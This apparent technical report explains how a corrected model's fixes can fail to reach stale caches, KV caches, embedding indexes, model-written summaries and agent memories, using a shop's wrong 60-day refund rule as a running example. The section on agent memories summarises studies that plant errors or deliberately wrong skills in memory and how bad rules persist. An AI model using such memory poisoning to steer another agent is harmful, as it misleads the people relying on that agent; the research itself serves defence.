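Including the model version in the key is enough to separate old answers from new ones in an exact-match cache. But a semantic cache looks for nearby embeddings, and adding "version 2" to the text of a question would barely change its embedding. The software has to store the version separately and search only entries with the right one, which it can do by giving each model version its own namespace, a separate section of the cache. The semantic cache in *Local-Splitter* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) has a namespace for each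 workspace and an expiry time, which protect users from outdated answers as their code changes, but neither identifies the model version that produced an answer.

Versioned keys, new namespaces and purges all leave the service with an empty cache. In the example, the model's load rises from 600,000 calls a day to as many as 1,000,000, then falls as the cache refills. Services that rely more on caching face a sharper rise. *SemanticALLI* (2026) describes a cache for data-analysis agents that stores intermediate steps as well as final answers. In one measurement, caching cut model calls to about 21% of the uncached number, so an empty cache would briefly raise them nearly fivefold. The paper calls invalidation and versioning "first-class concerns", though the changes it discusses are to things like database mappings and dashboard conventions.

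Purging a cache too early can let wrong answers back in. Suppose the shop purges its cache at noon but one server runs the flawed weights until 12:10. That server can add wrong answers to the cache, each with a new seven-day lifetime. The shop should purge only after the last old server has stopped, or use versioned namespaces, which keep the old model's answers separate from the corrected model's.

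For a narrow flaw, selective deletion requires far fewer new model calls than clearing the whole cache. If refund questions make up 3% of cached traffic, deleting every answer about refunds sends at most 12,000 requests a day back to the model instead of 400,000. The shop can search broadly, because deleting a correct answer adds only one model call. If the search still misses entries that account for a tenth of the flawed traffic, about 700 of the 7,000 wrong answers will reach customers.

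Revalidation saves little computation if the corrected model has to write a complete new answer each time. It takes less computation if the model only judges whether the stored answer follows the 30-day rule, but this check will pass an answer that gets the delivery charge wrong. Some operators may prefer to keep serving old entries while a background process checks them, starting with the most popular. Customers can still receive a flawed answer until the process reaches it.

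### Estimating when an answer is out of date

Mansoor and colleagues' study, from July 2026, offers an alternative to fixed expiry times for answers that a model wrote from web pages. In the simpler of its two versions, the cache estimates

chance that an answer is out of date = 1 − 2^(−1.5t/h),

where t is the answer's age and h is the half-life of pages on that kind of subject, the time in which half of them change. The factor 1.5 makes answers age faster than pages. The cache reuses an answer only while the estimate is at most 10%. The team put the half-life at 16 days for slowly changing facts, such as company policies, and 15 hours for financial facts and news. By the formula, the cache can reuse answers about the first for 1.6 days and about the second for 1.5 hours. If the answer is too old, the cache may still reuse the list of pages that an earlier search found, and the model writes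 a new answer.

The team collected 8,072 questions, added rewordings to bring the total to 31,201, and downloaded the pages again at intervals of up to seven days. The table shows the results after 24 hours. The learned version replaces the formula with a small neural network that also uses features such as the type of answer and how often each website changes.

| Method | Cache hits whose pages had changed | Searches saved |
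|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry for each type of question | 14.9% | 72% |
| Age formula | 3.3% | 98% |
| Learned version | 0.1% | 97% |

A language model judged that only 34.3% of 396 detected page changes would make the cached answer wrong. The method did much worse on outside question sets. On one, the learned version reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of those answers were wrong when a new search would have given the right one. On another, the learned version reused almost no answers, while the age formula reused answers for 25.1% of questions, and 16.3% of those answers were wrong.

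These figures measure changes in source pages, not corrections of the model. A page can change at any time, so an older answer is more likely to be out of date. Age is less useful after a correction, which makes every answer from the old model suspect at once, whether the model wrote it six days or one minute earlier. The method would also keep answers about stable facts longest, so it could preserve a flawed answer about history longer than one about share prices.

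Despite the high rate of saved searches, the learned version served stored answers to only 4,131 of the 31,201 questions, or 13%. For most of the rest, the cache saved a search but the model still wrote the answer, so a correction to the model would have taken effect. Operators who expect frequent corrections could store search results and answers separately, keeping the results for a long time and the answers for a short time.

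### Old computations under new weights

The intermediate results in a KV cache depend on the weights that produced them. For each token (a word or word fragment) in a prompt, each layer of the model multiplies the token's internal representation by weights to get a key and a value, which the cache stores. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, then combines the values accordingly. Suppose a representation of 2 is multiplied by a weight of 3 to get a value of 6. If a correction lowers the weight to 1.5, the value should fall to 3, but the corrected model will still use 6 if the server reuses the old cache.

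The cache's key determines whether this can happen. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, a program that runs language models on servers, divides a prompt into blocks, of 16 tokens in one example. It identifies each block by a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash, and extras such as the name of an adapter. If the shop corrects the 500th token of its instruction prompt, the first 31 blocks still match. The 32nd block and all later ones no longer match, so the server recomputes them. Reusing the first 31 is safe because a token's attention key and value do not depend on later text.

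New weights do not change the text, so every cached block still matches. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* states that "Block hashes do not cover the weights". An operator who starts a new server process with the corrected weights starts with an empty in-memory cache. But old computations can be reused if software replaces the weights in a running server, if a separate store keeps the computations after a restart, or if an operator updates an adapter without changing its name. vLLM discards the least recently used blocks when it needs space, so the blocks for a popular instruction prompt can stay in the cache indefinitely, as can a stored answer whose lifetime is renewed with each use.

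Developers replace weights in running servers routinely during reinforcement learning, when one group of machines generates rollouts while another trains the model. Their software handles old computations in different ways:

- vLLM can clear the cache when it pauses for new weights. Alternatively, developers can add a *salt*, an extra label in the hash, for each version of the weights, so that old blocks no longer match.
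- SGLang, another serving program, clears the cache by default when it loads new weights. Clearing fails if the developer has paused running requests "in place", because they need the cache to continue.
- PyTorch's *SGLangWeightSyncScheme*, a tool that sends new weights to SGLang, does not clear the cache by default. Its default puts running requests back in the queue, and it clears the cache only if the developer chooses to cancel them.
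- PSRL's *KV Cache Management* describes labelling each entry with the model version and skipping old ones, which avoids emptying the whole cache.

A developer whose service runs on several servers must apply the change to each one. If a separate program distributes requests among independent vLLM servers, the developer has to pause and resume each server individually.

Clearing the cache does not remove text already generated with the old weights. vLLM can pause an unfinished answer, load new weights and continue. If the flawed assistant had already written "You have 60", the corrected one would continue from those words. Cancelling unfinished answers avoids this, but means starting them again. vLLM and SGLang can also report which weights produced each token, so a developer can discard rollouts that mix old and new weights before training on them.

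### How much the old computations matter

Reusing old computations can be harmless when the weights have barely changed. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) updated a model's weights after every training step, while it was still generating answers. When they kept the old KV cache, the model's outputs diverged only slightly more than when they recomputed it. But each step changed the weights very little, whereas a correction is supposed to change what the model does.

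In *CacheReforge*, Cao, Mu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of accumulated changes. They made 32 updates to an adapter on Qwen2.5-7B to improve the model's answers about long texts. They then compared the updated model's scores when it read each text afresh and when it reused computations from before the updates.

| Task | Before the updates | Updated, text read afresh | Updated, old computations |
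|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking variables | 53.84% | 58.79% | 54.75% |
| HotpotQA questions | 7.07% | 16.36% | 7.01% |
| 2WikiMQA questions | 9.07% | 12.80% | 8.67% |

Reusing the old computations erased 4.04 of the 4.95 points gained on the first task and the whole gain on the other two. But after four or fewer updates, reusing them hardly changed the model's predictions on the two sets of questions, which is consistent with Piché and colleagues' result. The updates taught the model to do tasks better and did not correct a flaw, but the results suggest that an operator could load corrected weights and see little of the correction on prompts that the server had already processed.

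The effect also depends on which weights change, and updates to the weights that produce attention values did the most damage. Reusing the whole cache was safe in 37 of 72 combinations of update and training run on a smaller Qwen model. Recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in another 18, and all of them had to be recomputed in the remaining 17.

Cao and colleagues' method estimates which layers need recomputing after each update. In one test it did 5.44% of the work of a complete recomputation and cut the time spent maintaining the cache by 93.2%. The model's most likely next word matched that of a fully refreshed model 94.04% of the time, compared with 84.47% when it reused the entire cache. That may be good enough for gradual improvements, but it is a poor choice for a correction, because the mismatches in the remaining 6% or so could include the prompts that provoke the flaw.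 Clearing the cache avoids this risk, though the model must then read each prompt more slowly once.

Evidence from running services is much weaker. In the forum thread *How to adjust prefix-caching timeout*, a vLLM user reports that requests with the same opening kept producing endless repetition until a slight change to the instruction prompt stopped it. The user suspected the prefix cache, but nobody confirmed this. The new prompt changed both the text the model received and the cache key, and either change could have ended the repetition. A new cache salt would have separated the two explanations because it changes only the key. The shop can run the same test after Monday's update by sending one refund question with the usual settings and again with a new salt, repeating both if the answers vary by chance.

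## Retrieval indexes built with a flawed model

The corrected assistant answered "60 days" because the shop's index still held an old, incorrect summary. A flawed embedding model can also cause errors by putting correct text in the wrong place in the index. Suppose the shop's help page "Sending back a kettle" states the 30-day rule, but the model encoded it as though it were about delivery. A search for refunds would then miss the page, and the assistant would have to answer without it.

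The shop can fix a misplaced page by re-encoding it with a better embedding model, but it has to rewrite or delete a wrong summary.

### Why old and new embeddings do not mix

The numbers in an embedding have no fixed meaning. Training determines which texts lie close together, but not which direction represents a topic such as refunds. Two embedding models can therefore give the same similarity for every pair of texts and still use different coordinates, like two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east.

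Suppose the old model encodes the shop's refund page as (1, 0) and its delivery page as (0, 1). The new model agrees about how similar they are but has turned everything by 90 degrees, so it encodes them as (0, 1) and (−1, 0). A customer asks a question that is mostly about refunds, and the new model encodes it as (−0.28, 0.96). The question's cosine similarities to the two pages are:

| Stored embeddings | Refund page | Delivery page |
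|---|---|---|
| Both new | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| Both old | −0.28 | 0.96 |
| Refund new, delivery old | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With old embeddings, the search returns the delivery page, and with a mixture of old and new ones, the results don't distinguish between the two pages. If both models produce embeddings of the same length, the database accepts the mixture without an error and keeps returning results, so people may not notice the problem.

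### Ways to change the embedding model

The standard way to replace an index is to encode every document with the new model, build a second index, test it, and then switch all searches to it. Until the switch, customers still get results from the old index. Vejendla (2025) estimates in *Drift-Adapter* that encoding on one graphics processor takes two to four days for 100 million items and three to six weeks for a billion.

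Some operators run the old and new indexes side by side during the transition and merge their results. This avoids an abrupt switch but needs about twice the serving capacity. The software has to encode each query with both models, and it should merge the results by rank rather than by similarity score, because the two models' scores may not be on the same scale. The old index keeps contributing flawed results until the operator retires it.

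Backward-compatible training avoids re-encoding by making the new model fit the old index. Computer-vision researchers introduced it in 2020 and tested it mainly on face recognition. The developer adds a term to the training error that penalises the new model when its embeddings stray too far from the old model's. Vejendla objects that this limits the new model for the sake of convenience. The method also requires control over the model's training, which someone who downloads a published embedding model doesn't have. A new model trained to agree with a flawed one may also learn some of the flaw.

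An embedding adapter is a separate program that converts the new model's embedding of each query into the old model's coordinates. It changes neither model, unlike the adapters that add weights to a language model. The operator encodes a sample of documents with both models and uses the pairs of embeddings to work out the conversion.

### Finding the best rotation

The simplest adapter is a rotation, found by a method called orthogonal Procrustes. Let each row of X be a sample document's new embedding and the matching row of Y its old one. The method finds the matrix R that minimises

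‖XR − Y‖², subject to RᵀR = I,

where the double bars mean the sum of the squares of all the entries. The condition allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the distances between embeddings unchanged. Expanding the expression gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes the trace as large as possible. A singular value decomposition splits XᵀY into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has non-negative numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals

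tr(VᵀRᵀU Σ).

The product VᵀRᵀU is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1. The trace is largest when they all equal 1, which happens when

R = UVᵀ.

In the shop's example, X has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and Y has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then XᵀY has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). This is already a rotation, so Σ is the identity and R is the same matrix. The customer's question becomes

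(−0.28, 0.96)R = (0.96, 0.28),

and the old index now correctly returns the refund page, with a similarity of 0.96.

Vejendla tested rotations and two more flexible adapters on three text collections and one image collection, each with a million items. He fitted them to 20,000 pairs and measured what share of the top ten results from an index fully re-encoded with the new model each one recovered. On text, rotations recovered 95% to 97% and a small neural network recovered 98% to 99%. Each adapter added less than 10 microseconds to a query. When the old embeddings came from GloVe, a much older and simpler method, the neural network recovered only 71.5%.

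The adapter did worst on documents at the border between two topics and on queries about rare names. A single conversion for the whole collection has to suit most documents, so it can miss changes that affect only a few, as many corrections do.

Vejendla claims that an adapter takes less than a hundredth as much computing as re-encoding, but he gives two very different estimates for re-encoding a million items: about 100 hours of processor time, and half an hour to an hour. If re-encoding takes the shorter time and training the adapter takes one to two minutes, the adapter is 15 to 60 times faster. The saving grows with the collection, because the adapter needs about the same number of pairs however many documents there are.

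### The flaw stays in the stored documents

An adapter changes the queries but leaves every document with its old embedding. Suppose the old model put "Sending back a kettle" at (0, 1), the same place it put the delivery page. The new model would put it beside the refund page, where the customer's question would match it at 0.96. With the adapter, the question matches it at 0.28, the same score as the delivery page. No adapter can separate these two pages, because documents with identical stored embeddings get identical scores for every query.

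The adapter learns to predict where the old model would have placed each text. If it did this perfectly for every query, the search would return exactly what it returned before the upgrade, including the errors.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argue that researchers have been comparing adapters with the wrong thing. In this November 2026 analysis, they point out that an operator who keeps the old index could simply keep the old model as well, so an adapter is worthwhile only if it beats the old model. In one typical upgrade, the old model found 83.35% of the passages that people had judged relevant, and the new model found 88.05%. The adapter had to recover at least

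83.35 / 88.05 = 94.7%

of the new model's recall to be worth using. A rotation recovered 46.8%, and the best of five kinds of adapter recovered 64%.

Adapters beat the old model in only one of 15 upgrades, between two sizes of the same Qwen embedding model. Recall rose by at most 0.44 percentage points in that upgrade, below the 0.5-point threshold Zhao and colleagues had set in advance.

The two studies measured success differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted a result as right if the new model would have returned it. Zhao and colleagues mostly used real search questions with answers that people had judged. Their test is closer to what the shop needs, since its customers ask questions and care whether the answer is right.

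### Re-encoding can wait but not disappear

Zhao and colleagues also tested window re-ranking, which improves search results while re-encoding is still under way. For each query, the old index selects a window of candidates, such as its top 50 documents. The new model encodes any it has not yet encoded, then ranks the whole window. A background job re-encodes the other documents.

The cost depends on how many different documents the windows touch. Let P(d) be the probability that one query's window contains document d. The probability that m independent queries all miss it is (1 − P(d))ᵐ, so the expected share of the N documents encoded after m queries is

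1 − average of (1 − P(d))ᵐ over all documents.

An operator can estimate this by running past queries on the old index, without encoding any documents. If the window holds K documents and all documents are equally likely to appear in it, P(d) is K/N. Zhao and colleagues proved that this even spread gives the highest possible cost. For a million documents, windows of 50 and 6,980 queries, the limit is

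1 − (1 − 50/1,000,000)⁶⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 29.5%.

The measured share was 25.4% to 26.5%, because some documents appear in many windows.

In the upgrade described above, the windows had covered 26.4% of the documents by the time all the test questions had arrived, and recall was within 0.23 points of the new model's. By then, an ordinary rebuild had encoded only 3% in the background and was still serving the old results. Windows of 25 covered about 15% of the documents, but recall in this upgrade then fell just short of the study's target. On a collection of 8.8 million passages, windows of 50 covered less than 4%. The windows make answers slower, since encoding 50 documents took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics processor.

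Reusing the old index doesn't reduce the total amount of encoding, because the operator can't retire that index until the new model has encoded all N documents. Reuse changes only when the encoding happens and how good the results are in the meantime.

Window re-ranking repairs a flaw unevenly, because the old index chooses the candidates. In the ten main text upgrades, 11% to 29% of the new model's top ten results were outside the old model's top 50. This hardly affected the measured recall, but the test had only about one judged passage per question. A document that the old model badly misplaced may never enter a window, and must then wait for the background job. An operator who knows which documents the flaw affected should encode those first. The software also searches the documents already encoded with the new model, so customers can find them straight away.

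| Method | Encoding needed before it can start | Flaw in the stored embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Full re-encoding and switch | All documents | Stays until the switch |
| Two indexes side by side | The documents in the new index | Stays until the old index retires |
| Backward-compatible training | None | Stays |
| Adapter | A sample (20,000 in Vejendla's tests) | Stays |
| Window re-ranking | None; each query encodes its own candidates | Disappears document by document |

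Zhao and colleagues suggest skipping the special methods, and perhaps the upgrade, if the new model improves recall by half a point or less. That advice suits general upgrades, but correcting a flaw may barely change average recall. If 1% of the test questions concern refunds and the new model raises recall on them from 50% to 90%, overall recall rises by only 0.4 points. The shop should measure recall separately on the questions that the flaw affected.

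### Text that a flawed model wrote

Re-encoding does not correct the summary that says "60 days". It may make the summary easier to find, because a better embedding model places it closer to questions about refunds.

Labels and database values generated by a model can cause trouble, just as summaries can. A model might label the refund page "out of date". If the software excludes pages with that label, customers never see the correct rule, even though the page and its embedding are both right. Another model might read thousands of pages and fill in a database field called "refund period" with "60". The assistant then receives the number without any surrounding text that might raise doubts.

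If the shop has published model-written articles, other companies' search systems may have copied them. The shop can correct its own website, but it can't delete an entry from someone else's index.

### Model-written errors in search results

AI search tools already cite a good deal of model-written text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A detection program flagged about 16% of the tools' cited sources as AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and the figure doesn't measure whether the sources were accurate.

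Models may also give their own writing too much weight. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from web pages, expand one or more of their answers into articles, and answer again with those articles among the sources. They repeated this for up to 30 rounds. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. This did not happen when they added no model-written articles.

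A single such article could start the process. When GPT-5.2 named the best Twitch streamers, one streamer went from appearing in half of its answers to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared often disappeared. The models cited their own articles more often than the original pages, even after Druck and Smith controlled for quality. Druck and Smith both work for a marketing company. They left out questions with one correct answer, so their experiments do not show that models would favour a wrong fact over a right one. But if an index contains both the shop's refund page and a model's summary of it, the operator should not assume that the model will rely on the page.

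Some model-written errors end up in sources that look reliable. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found that references to non-existent works in scientific papers were more common in subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (correlation 0.44). This does not prove that a model invented any particular reference.

Evidence from deployed products mainly concerns Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. xAI's model Grok writes the articles. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source multiple times*, The Guardian asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. One answer repeated a debunked claim about the historian Sir Richard Evans's work as an expert witness in David Irving's trial. GPT-5.2 did not cite Grokipedia when the newspaper prompted it to repeat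 false claims on better-known subjects, such as the January 6 insurrection. OpenAI replied that its search draws on a broad range of public sources and that citations show which ones informed an answer.

A few questions chosen by journalists can't show how often this happens. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, cite a March 2026 analysis by the company Ahrefs that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, about 1.4% of Wikipedia's roughly 25 million.

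They also found that nobody was correcting the articles. Readers can suggest changes, which Grok is supposed to review. In a sample of 34,519 pages, they found no decision on any suggestion after late April, and 13,002 suggestions were still pending in August. About 480 articles had archived copies from before and after 24 April, and none of them had changed. As a result, even simple facts were out of date, such as SpaceX's stock market listing in June.

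Adair (2026) writes in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that updates resumed in late September. In November, Adair, a journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him. Another article mixed up his life with that of a baseball manager who died in 2002. Both articles were labelled "fact-checked by Grok". A model that checks its own writing may miss the same errors again, and Grok proposes more than three-quarters of the changes it reviews, according to a Tow Center analysis reported in Columbia Journalism Review.

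Search tools seem to prefer well-known sites. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents cite pages from higher-ranked sites than those in their search results overall. This may filter out some obscure machine-written pages but is less likely to exclude Grokipedia, which one estimate ranked 11,022nd among the world's websites in June 2026.

The Guardian's example shows that a deployed assistant can retrieve and repeat an error from a model-written article. Nobody has established which version of Grok wrote the claim or whether a later version would have avoided it, so the example is not evidence that a correction failed to reach a copy. A researcher would have to track the same error in both the model and the index, before and after the correction, to show that.

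### Tracing, replacing and deleting the text

To repair its index, the shop must know which texts the flawed model wrote. The simplest way to keep track is to store the model version, instruction prompt, date and source documents with each text when the model writes it. The shop can then list everything the flawed version produced.

It must also find whatever other software has computed from those texts. Suppose the flawed assistant summarised the refund page, a nightly program combined ten summaries into a customer guide, and another model labelled the guide by subject. Deleting the summary leaves the guide, its label and its embedding in place, and perhaps some cached answers too. A safe order is:

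1. Hide all the affected texts from search.
2. Have the corrected model summarise the original refund page again.
3. Rebuild the guide from the new summary, then its label and its embedding.
4. Ask refund questions and read the passages that the search returns as well as the final answers.

If the shop rebuilds the guide before the summary, the wrong rule goes straight back in.

A record of edits must stay accurate when the text is rewritten. Grokipedia appears to have rewritten its articles on 14 March 2026. Its log had tied each suggested edit to a passage of text, and when those passages changed, the log relabelled many accepted edits as rejected. DiResta and Robertson found that the changes from several of these edits were still in the articles. Giving each text a permanent identifier, and a new version number at each rewrite, would avoid this problem.

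Without a record, the shop has to search for the error. It can encode the sentence "Customers have 60 days to return goods" and read the most similar texts in the index. This should find rewordings such as "two months", but it can miss a number in a database field or one sentence in a long guide. The shop can also review everything dated between the flawed model's launch and its replacement, although a text's date may show only when someone last copied it.

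Deleting a summary is often better than regenerating it. If the original page is in the index, the assistant can use that instead. Regeneration can also introduce new mistakes. If the corrected model makes an error in one summary in a thousand, rewriting 10,000 summaries adds about ten errors.

Replacing a text can leave part of the old one behind, because retrieval software usually splits long documents into passages and stores each separately. Suppose the old guide had five passages and the new one has four. If the software overwrites the passages by number, the old fifth passage remains, and it may be the one about refunds. The shop should delete all the old passages before adding the new ones.

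### Deletion markers and backups

Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, do not erase a deleted entry immediately. A common kind of index links each entry to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the closest match. Removing an entry can break routes to others, so the database adds a deletion marker, often called a tombstone, and leaves the entry out of search results. A later clean-up, called compaction in some systems, repairs the links and erases the data.

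A marker stops the wrong summary from reaching customers as long as every search skips marked entries. If the service runs several copies of the database, any copy that has not yet received the marker will keep returning the summary. A program that reads the stored files directly, for instance to collect training data, may ignore markers. The shop should check each copy and run the clean-up before exporting any data.

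Restoring a backup can completely undo a deletion. Suppose the shop backs up its index on Sunday, deletes the wrong summary on Monday, and loses a disk on Wednesday. Restoring Sunday's backup brings the summary back without its marker. To prevent this, the shop can keep a list of deletions outside the database and apply it to any restored copy before customers can search it. The list should also cover any old index kept in case a new embedding model fails.

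The summary can return even without a restoration if the shop deletes it only from the index. Many systems regularly compare the index with a folder of source documents and add whatever is missing. If the summary is still in that folder, the system will add it back at the next comparison, and the corrected model may compute a new embedding for the same mistaken text.

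## Agent memories written by a flawed model

An agent's memory can hold its own past work as well as facts. Suppose the shop also runs an agent that decides refund requests. In July, while its model still had the flaw, the agent approved the return of a kettle that a customer had bought 45 days earlier, and its software saved the case. On Friday, after the correction, another customer asks to return a toaster she bought 47 days ago. The software retrieves the kettle case and gives it to the model as an example. The corrected model would refuse if it saw only the request, but it may approve the refund when it also sees the example. If it does, the software saves a second wrong case for the model to imitate.

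Such a memory works in a loop:

1. The software searches the memory for tasks similar to the new one.
2. It gives the model those tasks, together with what the agent did each time.
3. The model carries out the new task, using the old ones as examples.
4. The software may save the new task and the agent's actions, and may also have the model write a general lesson from them.

A memory can also contain observations, such as an order date that the agent looked up in a database. These are as reliable as their source, but actions and lessons reflect the model's judgement and can contain its flaws.

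The evidence on corrected models is indirect, because none of the five studies described here corrects a model and then measures the effect of memories the model wrote before the correction. Three mainly plant errors in memory, and the other two mainly study errors that agents made themselves while their models stayed the same.

### Agents repeat what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran three GPT-4o-mini agents through long series of tasks. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path over the next few seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The more a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more the agent's output resembled the output stored with that earlier task. The team calls this *experience-following*.

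The driving agent showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so it is not confined to small models. However, the paper's appendix describes a comparison between the agent's path and the correct path, not the retrieved one, and this would measure accuracy instead of imitation. The evidence is clearer for the health-records agent, for which the team used a program that detects copied code.

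The team also varied what the agents saved. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly.

| What the agent saved | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond its 100 to 180 starting examples | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every task | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Tasks that a language model judged successful | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
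| Tasks that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing, though only slightly for network attacks. To measure the harm from errors in the stored actions, the team repeated the driving runs with the same retrieved tasks but replaced each stored path with the correct one. From the start, the agent did worse with ordinary memory than with error-free memory. The gap widened when the agent saved every task or relied on the language model's judgement. It narrowed with the strict check, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with ordinary memory.

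Bad records can do harm even if the agent saves nothing new. When the team added random errors to the driving agent's starting examples and kept the memory fixed, performance fell quickly within 500 tasks. If the shop turns off case saving on Monday, new errors will stop accumulating, but the agent can still imitate the kettle case.

Xiong and colleagues tested two rules for deleting records. The first removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved recently. The second removes a record after about five retrievals if the tasks that used it went badly on average. With the strict check, the second rule raised accuracy on health-record tasks from 38.89% to 42.65%. Using both rules raised it to 42.88% and left 248 records instead of 1,012. But when a language model judged the results, the second rule lowered accuracy on network-attack tasks from 60.67% to 53.08%. The team explains that such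 a judge can mistake good records for bad ones.

This kind of deletion would help the shop only after several customers had received wrong decisions. It also requires a judge that has the 30-day rule. A judge that accepts 60 days as plausible would count the kettle case as a success and keep it.

### How a deleted error comes back

Deleting a bad rule from an agent's memory may not remove it for good. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) distinguishes two ways an error persists. It *propagates* when the agent retrieves a bad rule and follows it. It is *reproduced* when the agent's actions under that rule go into memory and the model later derives the same rule from them.

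Suppose the refund agent wrote the rule "approve returns within 60 days" in June and followed it all summer. The shop later deletes the rule but keeps the records of past refunds. The software then has the corrected model write a lesson from them, and they include approvals on days 41, 45 and 52. The model may conclude that the shop accepts returns for about eight weeks. That would accurately summarize the agent's decisions, even though the decisions were wrong.

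The October 2026 paper breaks the process into three probabilities. Let q be the chance that the cases used to write a new rule include one influenced by a bad rule. Let α be the chance that the new rule is also bad when this happens, and η the chance that the software then stores it. The chance of all three is

q × α × η.

If these are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then 6% of attempts to write a rule add a bad one to memory by this route. Leaving out the affected cases reduces q to zero, and checking rules before storing them lowers η. Correcting the model may lower α if the corrected model recognises that the old decisions were wrong. Deleting the original rule does not change the cases, so deletion alone may not prevent another bad rule.

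The paper's remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores cases and their outcomes but no lessons. For each task, the agent receives either similar past cases or guidance that a model writes from them: actions to copy, a plan, or mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on what has worked on similar tasks. The software discards the guidance when the task ends.

The researchers tested this with three models on simulated household chores, online shopping and science tasks. After ten rounds of practice, agents with Anti-Persistence completed 59.9% of new tasks on average, compared with 53.5% for agents that stored only cases, 49.0% for those that stored only lessons and 49.3% for those that stored both. In a more direct comparison, agents generated guidance in the same way and then either discarded or stored it.

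| Model and task | Guidance discarded | Guidance stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household chores | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household chores | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0% | 47.3% |

These results favour discarding guidance, but they don't show that reproduction caused the difference, since stored guidance can also do harm when the agent uses it directly. To look for reproduction, the researchers flagged lessons if agents succeeded less often when they retrieved them. In most of six settings, a lesson was more likely to be flagged if it came from cases influenced by another flagged lesson, by up to 55 percentage points. However, difficult tasks could explain both flags, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons were in each group.

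Another of the paper's tests comes closest to a corrected model reading a flawed model's notes, because one model wrote the skills and another used them. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of skills, one correct and one deliberately wrong, for Qwen3-Coder-Next to use on 30 tasks. Qwen completed 40% with the correct skills, 20% with the wrong ones and 23% with none. The last two results differ by about one task. The test may understate the harm wrong skills can do, because Qwen failed most of the tasks without any skills and had few successes to lose.

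Anti-Persistence alone would not solve the shop's problem. The software would discard each new lesson, but the July cases would remain. The shop also has to deal with those cases, because the agent could copy them directly or turn them into the same guidance again.

### Repairing what came from a bad record

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose a repair for an agent that has already acted on a bad record. Their method, *dependency-guided rollback*, requires the agent's software to log which records, messages and tool results went into each step. Someone must also have identified the bad record. The repair then works as follows:

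1. Draw a graph in which each record and step has an arrow to whatever used it.
2. Start from the faulty record, or from the step that wrote it if the log includes that step, and follow the arrows. A step that merely happened later does not count as affected.
3. Spare any affected item that also has support from an unaffected source.
4. Delete the faulty record. Quarantine unsupported records derived from it if they repeat its specific error, so that auditors can read them but the agent cannot.
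5. Mark the unsupported claims, plans and tool results as invalid, so that the agent cannot use them as evidence.
6. Replay the invalid steps that could affect the final answer, along with the step that wrote the faulty record, and write a new answer.

Suppose the refund agent has five records. On Friday, it uses record 1 to tell Ms Lee that she can still return her kettle. A nightly program wrote records 2, 3 and 4.

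| Record | Based on | Delete the source alone | Clear everything | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "The refund period is 60 days" | Flawed model's reading of the refund page | Deleted | Deleted | Deleted |
| 2. "Approve kettle returns within 60 days" | Record 1 | Stays | Deleted | Quarantined |
| 3. "Send a reminder five days before the 60-day limit" | Record 2 | Stays | Deleted | Quarantined |
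| 4. "Returned kettles need a padded box" | Record 1 and the courier's packing rules | Stays | Deleted | Stays |
| 5. "Ms Lee prefers email" | Ms Lee | Stays | Deleted | Stays |

If the shop deletes only record 1, the agent can still retrieve record 2 the next time someone asks about a kettle and give the same wrong answer. Clearing the whole memory removes the error, but the agent also loses the packing advice and Ms Lee's preference. Rollback removes the three wrong records and keeps the two good ones.

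The agent then reads the refund page again, writes a new record 1 that gives 30 days, and answers Ms Lee again. It does not need to repeat its search for her order, because that search did not depend on record 1. The shop must install the corrected model before the replay, or the agent may write "60 days" again. Rollback cannot recover a refund the shop has already paid.

A record can easily pass the quarantine test and stay active. The test checks it for details, such as numbers and dates, that appear in the faulty record but in no clean one. If record 3 said "send a reminder on day 55", it would stay active, because record 1 does not contain the number 55. A record is also kept if it has a single unaffected source, even one that supports only part of it. For derived records, a user's message counts as an unaffected source. If the agent had written record 2 while handling a customer's request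 and cited her message, rollback would have kept the record.

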